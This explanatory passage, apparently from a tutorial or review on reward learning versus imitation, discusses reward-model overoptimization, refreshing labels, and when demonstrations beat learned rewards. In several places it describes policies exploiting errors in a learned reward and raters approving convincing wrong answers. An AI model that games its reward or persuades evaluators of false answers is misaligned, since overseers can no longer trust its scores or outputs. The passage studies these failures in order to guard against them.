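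**Fresh labels** on the policy's current behavior address the cause more directly, because they correct the reward model on that behavior. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that splitting training over a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the gold score by β · d · log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, two rounds would raise it from 1.2 to 2.6.

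This is only a prediction, and it assumes that every round works as well as the first. McKinney and colleagues' results fit the prediction, since policies did well while new comparisons kept arriving and often failed once the reward was frozen. But new labels help only if the raters can judge the new behavior. The hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study would have kept approving convincing wrong answers.

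### When imitation is the better choice

Imitation is usually better when good demonstrations are plentiful and cover the situations the policy will meet. Training on a learned reward can then improve the policy only a little, as in Luo and colleagues' cable-clipping task, and the policy can still exploit errors in the reward.

Imitation is also preferable when practice is difficult. Ho and Ermon's adversarial method needed millions of steps in simulation, which would be infeasible on a physical robot that wears out or breaks what it drops. If practice is difficult but demonstrations are easy to collect, collecting more demonstrations is likely to be the better use of resources.

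Imitation is also safer when the reward model is unreliable on the behavior the policy will produce as it trains. Warning signs include very few comparisons, training data with no failures, raters who can't verify what they approve, and a frozen reward model reused for a new policy or environment. A reward model can have all of these problems and still be accurate on held-out examples from the old policy. A more useful test is to sample the new policy's behavior during training and have careful judges compare the attempts the reward model scores highest with ordinary ones. If the highest-scoring attempts are no better, further training on that reward is more likely to do harm than good.
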